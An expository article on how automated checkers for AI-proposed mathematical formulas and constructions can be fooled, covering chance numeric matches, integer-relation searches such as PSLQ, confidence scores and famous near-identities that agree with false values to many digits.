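# How automated checkers for AI mathematical discoveries can be fooled

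## What does an automated checker of a mathematical discovery test?

An automated checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed mathematical answer without a person reading it. Mathematicians have long used such programs to test formulas that turned up in computer experiments. They matter more now because AI systems propose formulas, geometric constructions and whole proofs faster than people can referee them, so a checker's output often determines which ones a person reads. A checker tests only a specific, limited property, such as whether two decimals agree, and a wrong or empty answer can sometimes pass.

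### Hard to find, cheap to test

Checkers are useful because testing an answer can take far less work than finding it. *Exploratory Experimentation and Computation* (Bailey and Borwein, 2015) gives the example of the number theorist D. H. Lehmer, who could not factor 6992962672132097 in 1932. One multiplication confirms that it equals 73 × 95794009207289. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry the generator-verifier gap and builds on it in HorizonMath, a collection of 113 mostly unsolved problems for AI systems.

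Three kinds of checker exploit the gap. A numeric-match check computes a formula's value and accepts the formula if that value agrees, to a set number of digits, with a reference value, which is the target number computed independently to high precision. *Closed Forms* (Borwein and Crandall, 2010) describes a family of integrals from physics whose values approach 0.63047350…. No one recognised this number until a lookup program matched it to 2e^(−2γ), where γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant, and the proof came later.

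A scoring or property-checking program takes an object instead of a formula, and either measures it or tests whether it has the required properties. For example, a program can calculate the area covered by 128 overlapping thin triangles. The goal is to slide the triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, found an arrangement with area 0.10915, smaller than the earlier record of 0.11481 from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

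A formal proof checker takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a language such as Lean, and tests every step against fixed rules of logic. Its reliability depends on a small core program called the kernel. Math Inc. (2026) used its AI system Gauss to help formally verify the densest packings of equal spheres in dimensions 8 and 24, which Maryna Viazovska and collaborators had already proved on paper.

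The history of the Kepler conjecture, the three-dimensional packing problem, shows why mathematicians want computers to check even proofs that people have already accepted. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on more than three gigabytes of code and computed results. As Bailey and Borwein recount, the *Annals of Mathematics* at first planned to print it with a cautionary note. Hales then began a years-long project to put the whole proof into a form that a computer could check.

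How much a checker's acceptance proves depends on what it tests. A Latin square is a grid where every symbol occurs exactly once in each row and column. Two Latin squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every possible pair of symbols exactly once. Wang and colleagues ask for three 10 × 10 Latin squares, each orthogonal to the other two, which nobody had found or ruled out when they set the problem. A program that counts the pairs tests the definition itself, so if three grids pass and the program has no bug, the problem is solved. A formal proof checker is similarly decisive, but only about the statement someone typed into it. A numeric-match check is weaker because it tests only a consequence of being right, and two different numbers can agree to 20 digits.

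### What counts as a closed form

The target formula in a numeric-match check is usually a closed form, meaning a finite expression built from an agreed list of constants and functions. Under almost any such list, π²/6 is a closed form, but the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which has the same value, is not.

The difficulty is the word "agreed". Borwein and Crandall call the term "closed form" "virtually devoid of rigor" and offer seven definitions, none of which they consider final. They write that its meaning varies with the community and the period. Nearly everyone would accept π + log 2, in their view, but some mathematicians would reject γ. Anyone who rejects γ would also have to reject 2e^(−2γ). A list of accepted functions can also grow without limit. According to an encyclopedia entry they quote, anyone can define a new function to be the troublesome infinite sum, which gives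 the sum a closed form.

*What is a closed-form number?*, by Chow, gives a strict definition that admits only numbers reachable from 0 by arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. The number π qualifies as −i log(−1), and so do ordinary roots and the values of trigonometric functions at numbers already admitted. The real solution of x + eˣ = 0, about −0.567, probably does not qualify. Chow conjectures that it doesn't and shows that this would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, a famous unproved statement about exponentials. But Borwein and Crandall write the same number without its minus sign as W(1), using a standard function called Lambert's W, and call it "a splendid closed form".

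The definition of "closed form" is a matter of convention. Chow wants it to mean "explicit", in roughly the sense a good high-school student would recognise. Borwein and Crandall accept functions that have a substantial literature and fast algorithms. Wang and colleagues also take the broader view and allow any special function that a standard Python library for high-precision arithmetic supports. Whoever builds a checker has to choose a list of allowed functions, and a formula that passes under one list can fail under another.

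Borwein and Crandall think closed forms are worth this trouble mainly because they give insight, and secondarily because they speed up calculation. One of their examples is a pendulum that starts from the horizontal. Its period is longer than the textbook formula for small swings predicts, by a factor of exactly √π/Γ(3/4)², or about 1.18. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The exact factor shows that the pendulum's period is related to a function mathematicians have studied for centuries, which is not apparent from the decimal 1.18.

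### A formula that held up

The same gamma values appear in one of the clearest AI successes of this kind. Takahashi (2024), in *Basis of spinors expressed by differential forms and calculating its norm*, was looking for a new way to write spinors, the two-component objects that physicists use to describe particles such as the electron. The norm of such an object, a measure of its size, came out as an integral:

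I₀ = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 + √z)/(1 + z)³ · [2E(z) − (1 − z)K(z)] dz

K and E are the complete elliptic integrals. K(m) is the integral of 1/√(1 − m sin²θ) for θ from 0 to π/2, and E(m) is the integral of √(1 − m sin²θ) over the same range. Takahashi gave the value as about 1.774 and said the closed form was unknown.

Wang and colleagues put the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which returned a few lines of code for this expression:

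I₀ = Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π

The two terms are about 0.92704 and 0.84721, and they add up to 1.77425. The second term is the reciprocal of the pendulum's factor. At higher precision, the formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits.

On their own, the 140 matching digits would show only that any difference between the formula and the integral is too small to appear in those digits, assuming the program that computed the integral was sound. This is strong evidence that the formula is correct, because the model had only the first few digits to work from, and the expression is short and uses small whole numbers, which left little room to tune it to the rest. Wang and colleagues still classify any match without a proof as a conjecture.

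They also print a derivation, and it runs as follows. Put z = t². An old identity, Landen's transformation, merges the two elliptic integrals in the bracket into one:

2E(t²) − (1 − t²)K(t²) = (1 + t) · E(4t/(1 + t)²)

Changing the variable to x = (1 − t)/(1 + t) then gives

I₀ = (8√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 − x²)/(1 + x²)³ · E(1 − x²) dx

The next move trades E for K. Consider the expression x[E(1 − x²) − K(1 − x²)]/(1 + x²)². Its derivative is

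[2(1 − x²)E(1 − x²) + (3x² − 1)K(1 − x²)]/(1 + x²)³

The expression itself goes to zero at both ends of the range, so this derivative integrates to zero, and therefore

I₀ = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 − 3x²)/(1 + x²)³ · K(1 − x²) dx

This looks no easier, but it is a disguised second derivative. Define F(k) as the integral of k·K(1 − x²)/(k² + x²) for x from 0 to 1. Differentiating twice with respect to k and setting k = 1 produces the integral above, up to a constant, so that I₀ = (2√2/π)·F″(1). Classical transformations of elliptic integrals evaluate F outright:

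F(k) = π/(2√(1 + k²)) · K(1/(1 + k²))

At k = 1 the argument of K is 1/2, and two differentiations give

I₀ = 2E(1/2) − ½K(1/2)

K(1/2) has the closed form Γ(1/4)²/(4√π), and Legendre's relation, 2E(1/2)K(1/2) − K(1/2)² = π/2, then gives E(1/2). Substituting both values and using Γ(1/4)Γ(3/4) = π√2 yields the model's formula.

The derivation shows that the values agree in every digit, not only the computed ones. It also explains where the gamma values come from, and it does not depend on the software that evaluated the integral. The computed digits are still a useful check on the derivation, since an algebra mistake would almost certainly have caused a mismatch in the early digits.

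Agreement to more digits does not replace an argument of this sort. Borwein and Crandall report an eleven-term formula for E₅, an integral from the theory of magnetism. The formula agreed with the computed value to 240 digits, a hundred more than for I₀. They were "quite confident" of it but had no proof in 2010.

### Three ways of being fooled

A false positive is an answer that the checker accepts even though it is wrong or not the kind the problem asked for. A false negative is a correct answer of the right kind that the checker rejects. The formula for I₀ was neither, but related false positives could have occurred in three ways.

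The formula could have been false and still have matched every digit tested. Such matches happen without anyone cheating. Bailey and Borwein computed an integral of an infinite product of cosines and at first took its value to be π/8. Both numbers begin 0.39269908169872415480783… and first differ at the 43rd digit, so a check to 40 digits would have passed the false identity.

The answer could also have had the right value without being a discovery. A program that integrates Takahashi's expression numerically will return 1.77425… to any requested precision, but it adds nothing to what the problem already supplied. The same is true of an infinite series under another name. To catch such answers, Wang and colleagues add a compliance judge, a second language model that checks whether the submitted code follows the rules on form. Other kinds of checker have the same weakness. A search can return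 an object that is already in the literature, and a proof checker will accept a proof of something trivial.

A checker can also fail because of a defect in its software or in the stated problem. Bailey and Borwein once wanted to use a published formula for a double sum, but the sum came to −0.8729… and the formula gave 2.5093…. They ran PSLQ, an algorithm that searches for whole-number relations among constants, and it recovered the correct formula almost at once. Someone copying the formula into a manuscript had typed 51 instead of 151. The numerical comparison caught the mistake, but a checker that took its reference value from the misprinted formula would have rejected the correct one (a false negative) and accepted anything equal to the misprint (a false positive).

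Hardware and software errors can also make reference values wrong. In 1986, a computation of π to 29 million digits exposed both kinds of error in the Cray-2 supercomputer that ran it. The usual check is to compute the number again by a different method. When Yasumasa Kanada calculated about a trillion base-16 digits of π in 2002, he recomputed 20 of them, starting just past the trillionth place, with an algorithm that can produce distant digits without computing the earlier ones. The two results agreed.

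Requiring more digits protects only against false formulas. It doesn't catch a numerical integration presented as a closed form, or a misprinted problem, whose wrong answer can still be computed to any precision. Stricter rules on form do catch the disguised integration, but they also produce more false negatives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their compliance judge may reject valid solutions that use unusual but legitimate constructions. A judge working from Chow's list would have to reject the formula for I₀ unless someone could rewrite its gamma values using only exponentials and logarithms.

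## How likely is a wrong formula to match by chance?

A wrong formula can match a reference value by chance. Suppose a search could return any of N formulas whose values are spread evenly over an interval of length 1. A formula matches the target to D decimal places if its value falls in a window about 10^(−D) wide around the target, and on average that window contains about N × 10^(−D) of the values. With a million formulas, about a hundred will match a given target to four decimal places, and almost certainly none will match it to 20.

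A chance match becomes likely when N reaches 10^D. Odrzywolek (2020), in *Criteria for the numerical constant recognition*, states this as a stopping rule. If the target has a relative error of σ, a search should stop after about 1/σ distinct formulas, because beyond that it will probably match the target by accident.

### Six square roots for one number

Suppose a simulation returns 6.69065 and someone looks for a matching formula of the form √n/m, where n is a whole number below 100,000 and m is any whole number. For √n/m to be close to this number, n must be about 44.76m², so m cannot exceed 47. Each m gives about 13.4m² values per unit of length near 6.69065. Summing over m from 1 to 47 gives about 478,000 values per unit of length, or about 400,000 after removing repeats such as √8/2 = √2.

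Neighbouring values are therefore about 2.5 millionths apart on average, and some member of the family will usually lie within a few millionths of any target near 6.69. The counting rule predicts four matches to five decimals. There are in fact six:

√27978/25, √30261/26, √43019/31, √61283/37, √78965/42 and √82770/43

All of them round to 6.69065. Someone who saw only √30261/26 = 6.6906497 might take it for a discovery.

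A real lookup table behaves similarly. *How to hunt wild constants* (Stoutemyer, 2021) tests programs that guess formulas from decimals, including the Inverse Symbolic Calculator, a website that stores about 30 million constants and ignores the position of the decimal point. There are 90,000 possible five-digit inputs, so dividing the constants evenly among them gives about 330 matches each. Stoutemyer got 38 for 5.1235 and 360 for 5.1236. For seven-digit inputs, the same calculation gives about three matches, and two neighbouring inputs returned one and six. The estimate is roughly the right size, but it can be off by nearly a factor of ten for a particular input.

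### What a formula costs to write down

The size of a family is often easier to judge from the length of its formulas, because b bits (binary digits) can label 2^b different formulas. Each decimal digit corresponds to log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so a 20-digit match corresponds to about 66 bits. A formula that takes more than 66 bits to write down belongs to a family of more than 10²⁰ members. At least one of those should match any target to 20 digits, so the match gives the formula no support.

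Stoutemyer gives an example from WolframAlpha, a website that answers mathematical queries. Given 18 digits of 1 − 3√3/(1 + √3 + π), it returned the right expression, slightly rearranged, and two wrong ones. One of the wrong ones was 26534199π/722703038, which agrees with the target to about 17 digits. Its two whole numbers also have 17 digits in total.

Odrzywolek also compares a formula's length with the number of digits it matches, using an imaginary calculator with ten buttons, so that each press carries as much information as one decimal digit. The number 1.8226346… is √2 raised to the power √3. Entering that formula takes nine presses and reproduces all 19 digits of the target, or 2.11 digits per press. The wrong formula (π + ½)/2 takes five presses and gets three digits right, or 0.6 digits per press.

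The formula for Takahashi's integral I₀ passes this test easily at full precision. Even typed inefficiently as code, it takes about 50 characters, or 400 bits at eight bits each, while its 140 matching digits amount to 465 bits. A match to 20 digits would have been much less convincing, because it amounts to only 66 bits. On a calculator with 16 well-chosen buttons, the formula takes about 19 presses, or 76 bits. That figure is somewhat too high, since many sequences of presses are meaningless or repeat an earlier value, but it is close to 66.

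### One attempt can count as a trillion

N is the size of the expression family, which is the number of formulas the search could have returned, including those it never tried. N is easy to underestimate because good search programs examine very few candidates individually.

RIES, a free formula-guessing program, builds one table of values from simple expressions and another by applying operations to the target, then looks for a match between the two. In a run that Stoutemyer shows, the tables held 17 million entries between them after about three and a half minutes. Pairing those entries covered 7 × 10¹³ possible equations, which is the number to use for N.

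The same reasoning applies to a person or an AI system that submits a single formula. If they fitted it to the known digits, N is the number of formulas they could have submitted. N equals 1 only if they chose the formula before seeing any digits.

The number of candidate formulas in a family grows quickly. *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (Elimelech, David and colleagues, 2023) counts 3 × 10²² candidates in a single family of continued fractions, which are fractions whose denominators contain further fractions without end. Two polynomials of degrees 5 and 10, with integer coefficients from −10 to 10, supply the entries of each fraction. If the candidates' values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 300 of them would match any target in that range to 20 decimals.

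Integer relations show the problem most clearly. An integer relation is a set of whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ, not all zero, for which a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ = 0. If x₁ is the target and the other x's are known constants, solving for x₁ gives a formula. But approximate relations always exist. For example, five constants between 0 and 1 can be combined into about 10¹⁵ sums with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 1,000. These sums all lie between 0 and 5,000, so two of them must be within 5 × 10⁻¹² of each other. Their difference is a combination with coefficients between −1,000 and 1,000 that lies within 5 × 10⁻¹² of zero.

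With six constants and coefficients up to 10,000, the same argument gives 10²⁴ sums between 0 and 60,000, so some combination must lie within 6 × 10⁻²⁰ of zero. The best combination is usually even closer, and solving for the target divides the error by the target's coefficient. HorizonMath's 20-digit check would therefore accept some formula of this kind for practically any target.

### How PSLQ finds a relation

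PSLQ finds such combinations without trying 10²⁴ of them. With only two numbers, it works much like Euclid's method for finding a common divisor. For example, if the numbers are π² ≈ 9.8696044 and a target of 1.6449341, subtracting six times the target from π² leaves −0.0000002, which is rounding error, so the target appears to be π²/6.

For π and 1, which have no integer relation, the same procedure gives remainders of π − 3 ≈ 0.14, then 22 − 7π ≈ 0.0089, then 106π − 333 ≈ 0.0088, then 355 − 113π ≈ 0.00003. The remainders shrink as the whole numbers grow, but they never reach zero.

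For longer lists, Bailey and Broadhurst, in *Parallel Integer Relation Detection*, give the full procedure. In outline:

1. Scale the list of constants, and build from it a triangular table of numbers, H, that guides the search. Start a second table, B, to keep a record of the whole-number operations.
2. Pick a position in the list by comparing the weighted sizes of the diagonal entries of H. Swap the entry there with its neighbour, and rotate H to make it triangular again.
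3. Subtract whole-number multiples of some rows of H from others to keep the entries small. Make the matching changes to the list and to B. Every entry in the list is still a whole-number combination of the original constants (up to the initial scaling), and its coefficients stand in the corresponding column of B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one entry in the list drops to the level of rounding error. Its column in B is the proposed relation. If the whole numbers outgrow the working precision first, stop without an answer.

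At each round, H also gives a lower bound on the size of any relation not yet found, so a failed search still rules out smaller relations. Simple one-term series exist for ζ(2), ζ(3) and ζ(4), where ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and some people expected one for ζ(5). Bailey and Broadhurst used PSLQ to test the ratio between ζ(5) and the obvious candidate series. They report that if this ratio solves any polynomial equation of degree 25 or less with whole-number coefficients, the vector of coefficients has a length above 2 × 10³⁷.

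The size of the collapse in step 4 indicates how much confidence to place in a relation. During a run, the largest and smallest entries in the list usually differ by no more than two or three orders of magnitude. When PSLQ detects a relation, the smallest entry suddenly drops to about the last digit of working precision. Bailey and Broadhurst use the ratio of the smallest entry to the largest at that moment as a confidence level. A ratio of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ almost certainly means a true relation, but a small drop could mean that the program ran out of digits.

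There are about 10^(nd) ways to choose n coefficients of d digits each, so the constants must be known to at least nd digits before PSLQ can distinguish a true relation from accidental ones. Bailey and Broadhurst find that PSLQ usually needs only about 15 percent more digits than this minimum.

In *Approximate expressions for mathematical constants from PSLQ algorithm*, Lima (2009) worked near that limit, running PSLQ with 24 digits on a list of seven numbers. The list contained ζ(3), which has no known finite closed form in terms of more familiar constants, along with 1 and products and powers of constants such as π and log 2. PSLQ returned a relation with coefficients no larger than 472, which gives a formula for ζ(3) that is correct to 21 decimals and wrong at the 22nd. With seven coefficients of up to three digits, nd is 21, so a match about this close was expected even if no true relation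 existed. Lima presented the formula as an approximation, but a 20-digit check would have accepted it as an identity.

### Return on investment

Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer (2024), in *The Ramanujan Library*, turn this comparison into an automatic filter. Their library is a public database of constants and the relations among them, and a program extends it by running PSLQ on one set of constants after another. Most runs produce rubbish, so the program needs a way to discard it. They define the return on investment of a relation as

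d / (n + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here d is the number of binary digits to which the relation holds, n is the number of coefficients, and d₁ to dₙ are their lengths in binary digits. The extra n adds one bit per coefficient for a plus or minus sign. The denominator is the number of bits needed to write the relation down, so an accidental relation should score about 1. A true relation scores higher every time someone computes more digits, because d grows and the coefficients stay the same. Lima's formula holds to about 64 bits and takes 58 to write down, so it scores 1.1.

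Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer set the cutoff by experiment. They gave PSLQ lists of random numbers, which have no true relations, and averaged the scores over 100 runs for each list length. The averages rose with the length of the list but seemed to level off below 1.5. Individual scores varied around the averages, so the authors chose a cutoff of 2 to leave a generous margin. They repeated the experiment with LLL, another algorithm for finding integer relations. Its scores varied less, and a cutoff of 1.3 looked sufficient.

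A score of 2 is weaker evidence at low precision than at high precision. If a relation holds to 66 bits and takes 33 bits to specify, the odds of a chance match are about 1 in 2³³, or one in nine billion. If it holds to 20 bits and takes 10 to specify, the odds are about one in a thousand. The score also leaves out how many sets of constants the program has tried. At odds of one in a thousand, a few thousand sets would be enough to produce false positives. Stoutemyer's own program, AskConstants, subtracts the bits needed to specify the relation from the bits of agreement instead of dividing, which better accounts for the effect of precision.

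Neither weakness matters much for the relations in the published list. After several months on an eight-core machine, the search had produced the 118 relations that Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer display, 43 already known and 75 new to them. Most hold to about 53,000 binary digits, or 16,000 decimal digits, and score in the thousands. One of the weakest scores only 4, but it holds to 226 bits and takes only about 56 to specify, so chance is not a plausible explanation for any of the relations.

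Some of the relations also support one another. The search linked three continued fractions with unknown values to log 2, two at a time. Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer later noticed a pattern that would give the three values in terms of log 3, log(3/2) and log(4/3). If the pattern is right, the links to log 2 follow from simple arithmetic, such as 3/2 × 4/3 = 2. Accidental matches would not be expected to fit together like this. The pattern is still listed as a conjecture, although Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer proved 47 other continued-fraction formulas.

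### What became of the Ramanujan Machine's conjectures

The library grew out of the Ramanujan Machine, a project that generates conjectured formulas for constants such as π and e. Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019), in *The Ramanujan Machine*, describe its main method. The program computes a large number of continued fractions to about ten digits and stores them in a table. It then computes simple expressions in a chosen constant and looks each one up. Many of the hits are false, so it recomputes both sides to more digits and discards the pairs that separate. One survivor was

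e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

Raayoni and colleagues use the counting rule to argue that the surviving formulas are not chance matches. With 10⁹ formulas and agreement to more than 50 digits, they put the probability of a random match below 10⁻⁴⁰. They tested their conjectures to as many as 2,000 digits but said that this did not replace a proof.

Many of these conjectures now have proofs. By May 2020, mathematicians outside the project had proved several of the formulas for π and e, including the one above. *A Note on the Ramanujan Machine* (2022) reports that a computer can prove several of the conjectures "with virtually no effort". The largest batch of proofs came from a Tokyo high school, in Yamamoto's *Proof and generalization of conjectures of Ramanujan Machine* (2024), which proves 38 conjectures, 31 of them as special cases of one general formula. They include formulas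 for π², log 2 and Catalan's constant (1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …).

One formula that Raayoni and colleagues listed as unproved in 2020 shows how this works:

8/π² = 1 − 1/(7 − 24/(19 − 135/(37 − …)))

The numbers 1, 7, 19, 37 are the differences between successive cubes, and the numerators 1, 24, 135 follow the rule 2n⁴ − n³. Setting the three adjustable parameters in Yamamoto's general formula to 0, 0 and −½ produces this continued fraction and gives its value as 4 divided by the sum of 1/(n + ½)² over n = 0, 1, 2, …. That sum equals 4(1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + …), which is π²/2 by Euler's work on such series, so the continued fraction equals 8/π².

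Other conjectures were still open when these papers appeared, and the project was adding new ones faster than people could prove them. Elimelech and colleagues extended the search to more than 5,000 volunteers' computers and found hundreds of new formulas. Most of the examples they printed were still unproven in 2023.

### When values are not random

All these odds assume that formula values are spread like random numbers, with no special tendency to land near the target. Odrzywolek says the true distribution is unknown. A histogram of the first 20,000 real values from each of four imaginary calculators showed many small numbers and a long tail of large ones, and no standard statistical curve fitted it well. This unevenness is fairly harmless, because it changes the expected number of matches by some factor and a few extra digits make up for it. The lookup that returned 38 entries for one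 input and 360 for the next is an example.

Mathematically related formulas cause more trouble because their values can be nearly equal. Stoutemyer points out that e¹⁸, 2 sinh 18 and 2 cosh 18 differ by only about one unit in the 16th significant digit. This is because 2 sinh 18 equals e¹⁸ − e⁻¹⁸, 2 cosh 18 equals e¹⁸ + e⁻¹⁸, and e⁻¹⁸ is tiny. The values of 1/cos(1/999) and cosh(1/999) differ by less than 2 × 10⁻¹³ because both functions are very flat near zero. If a program's list contains only one formula from such a group, it will return that formula even when another is correct.

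Bailey and Borwein's cosine integral is a far more extreme case, matching π/8 for 42 digits before differing at the 43rd. Writing down π/8 takes perhaps a dozen bits, and 42 matching digits carry about 140 bits, so by the counting rule the odds of a chance match are about 1 in 10³⁸. The structure of the integral forces its value close to π/8, so the match is indeed not due to chance.

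## Which false identities agree to many digits, and why?

A near-identity is a pair of different numbers that agree to many digits. The cosine integral and π/8 are one such pair, and mathematicians have built others on purpose. In *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, Borwein and Borwein (1992) printed twelve formulas for infinite sums and invited readers to work out which were true. Five are exact. The other seven are false but would pass a 20-digit check, because they hold to 30, 99, 240, 267, more than 18,000, about half a billion and more than 42 billion digits.

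Each of the seven is close for a definite reason, and the reason usually suggests a cheap test that exposes the error.

### Patterns that break late

The simplest of the seven counts digits. Let a(n) be the number of odd digits of n that stand in odd places, counting from the right, so that a(901) = 2. The claim is

a(1)/10 + a(2)/10² + a(3)/10³ + … = 10/99

When n is below 100, its only odd-numbered place is the units place, so a(n) is 1 when n is odd and 0 when n is even. The sum therefore begins 0.101010…, as 10/99 does. At n = 100 the hundreds digit also counts, so a(100) is 1 instead of 0, and the sum first differs from 10/99 at the 100th decimal. If a(n) counted only places 1, 11, 21 and so on, the first difference would come at the ten-billionth decimal.

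Another of the seven uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh π = 0.99627…, and the symbol ⌊x⌋, which means x rounded down to a whole number:

⌊tanh π⌋/10 + ⌊2 tanh π⌋/10² + ⌊3 tanh π⌋/10³ + … = 1/81

The blog post *Close but no cigar* explains why the sum of ⌊n tanh π⌋/10ⁿ over n ≥ 1 matches 1/81 to 268 decimal places but does not equal it. Since tanh π is about 0.0037279 less than 1, n tanh π falls short of n by less than 1 up to n = 268, and rounding down gives n − 1. If that held for every n, the sum would be 0/10 + 1/100 + 2/1000 + …, which is exactly 1/81. At n = 269 the gap reaches about 1.0028 and rounding down gives 267, or n − 2, so the 269th decimal is 6 instead of 7.

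The 30-digit case is a sum over the powers of 2, starting at 2¹, in which each term is the number of even digits in 2ⁿ divided by 2ⁿ. The sum agrees with 3166/3069 to 30 digits but is not equal to it. The same sum with odd digits is exactly 1/9, so subtracting 1/9 from the sum for all digits gives the even-digit sum. The value 3166/3069 comes from assuming that 2ⁿ has ⌊3n/10⌋ + 1 digits in total. This is a rule of thumb based on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 being close to 1,000, which means that ten doublings add about three digits. The rule first fails at 2¹⁰³, which has 32 digits instead of 31.

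For all these sums, examining later terms is a better test than computing more decimals. A 20-digit check covers only about the first 20 terms of a sum in powers of 1/10, and about the first 66 of a sum in powers of 1/2. But the numerators are small whole numbers, so a program can quickly compare thousands of them with the supposed pattern.

Bradshaw and Vignat (2023), in *Dubious Identities*, added five new puzzles to the collection, one of them a digit sum. Multiply the number of even digits in n by 10⁵, subtract the number of odd digits divided by 10⁵, and call the result c(n). Then

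c(0) + c(1)/10 + c(2)/10² + … = 11111111111/110000

holds to more than 100 decimals. The fraction on the right accounts only for units digits. Odd digits first appear in the tens place at n = 10, where they contribute −10⁻¹⁰/10⁵, and even digits first appear there at n = 20, where they contribute 10⁵/10²⁰. Both have size 10⁻¹⁵, and the whole contribution of the tens place cancels. In the hundreds place the corresponding sizes are 10⁻¹⁰⁵ and 10⁻¹⁹⁵, which do not cancel. A 20-digit check would accept the formula. Changing 10⁵ to 10⁴ exposes it, because the tens place no longer cancels and the matching fraction fails at about the 14th decimal.

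### Why 163 gives almost a whole number

The most famous near-identity is

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

The number e^(π√163) is less than a trillionth below a whole number. The relative difference is about 3 parts in 10³⁰, so a check of 20 significant digits would accept the whole number as its value, but a check of 20 decimal places would reject it.

The cause is a fact about the j-function, which number theorists use to classify elliptic curves. At the point associated with 163, its series expansion gives

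640320³ = e^(π√163) − 744 + 196884/e^(π√163) − …

The left side is a whole number because 163 is a Heegner number, the largest of the nine. For most other values, the corresponding quantity is not whole. Rearranging shows that e^(π√163) is 640320³ + 744 minus a correction of about 196884/e^(π√163), or 7.5 × 10⁻¹³. The correction is larger for the next smaller Heegner numbers, at 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for 67 and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for 43.

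Borwein and Borwein use the same fact for their half-billion-digit example. The cube root of e^(π√163) is about 640320.0000000006, so multiplying it by n and rounding down gives 640320n until n reaches about 1.65 billion. The sum of these rounded values, each divided by 2ⁿ, therefore appears to be 1280640. Each term determines about one binary digit, and 1.65 billion binary digits are roughly 500 million decimal digits. A calculator that shows 16 digits is enough to distinguish the cube root from 640320.

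### A sum that imitates an integral

The 42-billion-digit example is a formula for π, in which n runs over all the integers, positive and negative:

(10⁻⁵ · Σ e^(−n²/10¹⁰))² = π

The sum adds up the areas of strips of width 10⁻⁵ under the bell curve e^(−x²), and the total area under that curve is √π. This explains why the formula is roughly right. Calkin and Gallagher (2024), in *No π for you!*, find the size of the error with an identity for the theta function, θ(t) = Σ e^(−πn²t):

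θ(t) = θ(1/t)/√t

Set t = 1/(10¹⁰π). Then θ(t) is exactly the sum in the formula, and the identity turns it into 10⁵√π · θ(10¹⁰π). In this new theta function, the n = 0 term is 1, the terms for n = 1 and n = −1 add 2e^(−10¹⁰π²), and the rest are far smaller. Dividing by 10⁵ and squaring gives

π · (1 + 4e^(−10¹⁰π²) + …)

The left side of the formula therefore exceeds π by about 3.07 × 10^(−42863147299).

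Computing enough digits to see this would be impractical, because it would take some 30 billion terms, each to about 43 billion digits. An easier test is to replace 10⁵ with a smaller number a, and 10¹⁰ with a². The result then exceeds π by about 4πe^(−π²a²). With a = 1, a pocket calculator gives 3.1422 instead of 3.1416. With a = 2 the excess is 9 × 10⁻¹⁷, and with a = 3 it is 3 × 10⁻³⁸, so a 20-digit check would accept the formula for a = 3 and every larger whole number. The 18,000-digit example works the same way, with powers of 10 in place of powers of e.

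Bradshaw and Vignat argue that the strips are the real reason for the accuracy and that any probability curve would do. This seems too strong. The curve e^(−|x|) has total area 2 and a sharp corner at zero, and strips of the same width give 2.0000000000167, which is wrong at the 11th decimal. The bell curve does much better because it is extremely smooth, a property the theta identity captures.

The choice of curve also matters. Their variation replaces the bell curve with (1 + x²)^(−λ), whose area is the beta function value B(½, λ − ½). For λ = 1 this area is π, and the strips match it to more than 272,000 decimals, far fewer than the bell curve's 42 billion but still enough to pass a 20-digit check.

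Bradshaw and Vignat also state that the error stays below about 10^(−136440) for every λ above ½, which cannot be right. The n = 0 term alone contributes 10⁻⁵ to the sum whatever λ is, but the beta function shrinks towards zero as λ grows, and at λ = 10¹² it is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Testing an extreme value of λ therefore shows that both the identity and the claimed error bound are false.

Two more of their puzzles use wide strips, which makes the errors large enough that a 20-digit check would reject both. The sum of n²e^(−n²/2) over all integers n looks equal to the sum of e^(−n²/2), but the ratio is about 0.99999979. With n⁴ in place of n², the ratio looks like 3 but is about 3.000007.

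### Integrals that stop being π/2

The integral of sinc x = (sin x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2. It remains π/2 when the integrand is multiplied by sinc(x/3), then also by sinc(x/5), and so on up to sinc(x/13). Including sinc(x/15) lowers the value to about 0.499999999992646π, which is 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ below π/2. *Ten Problems in Experimental Mathematics* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2006) reports that the researcher who discovered this and the company that sold the software both blamed a bug, although the software's result was correct.

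Bailey and colleagues explain the drop by comparing the volumes of two solids, which can also be expressed as a probability. The integral equals π/2 times the probability that a sum of random numbers lies between −1 and 1, where the first number is chosen between −1/3 and 1/3, the second between −1/5 and 1/5, and so on. With terms up to 1/13, the sum cannot exceed 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13 = 0.955, so the probability is exactly 1. Including 1/15 raises the maximum to 1.022, so the sum can fall outside the range, but only if all seven numbers are near their limits on the same side.

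Bäsel and Baillie (2015), in *Sinc integrals and tiny numbers*, give an exact formula for the first miss in such a sequence. Here, with s = 1/3 + … + 1/15, the probability of falling outside the range is

(s − 1)⁷ / (2⁶ · 7! · (1/3)(1/5)…(1/15)) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹

It is so small mainly because s − 1 is only 0.0218 and the formula raises it to the seventh power.

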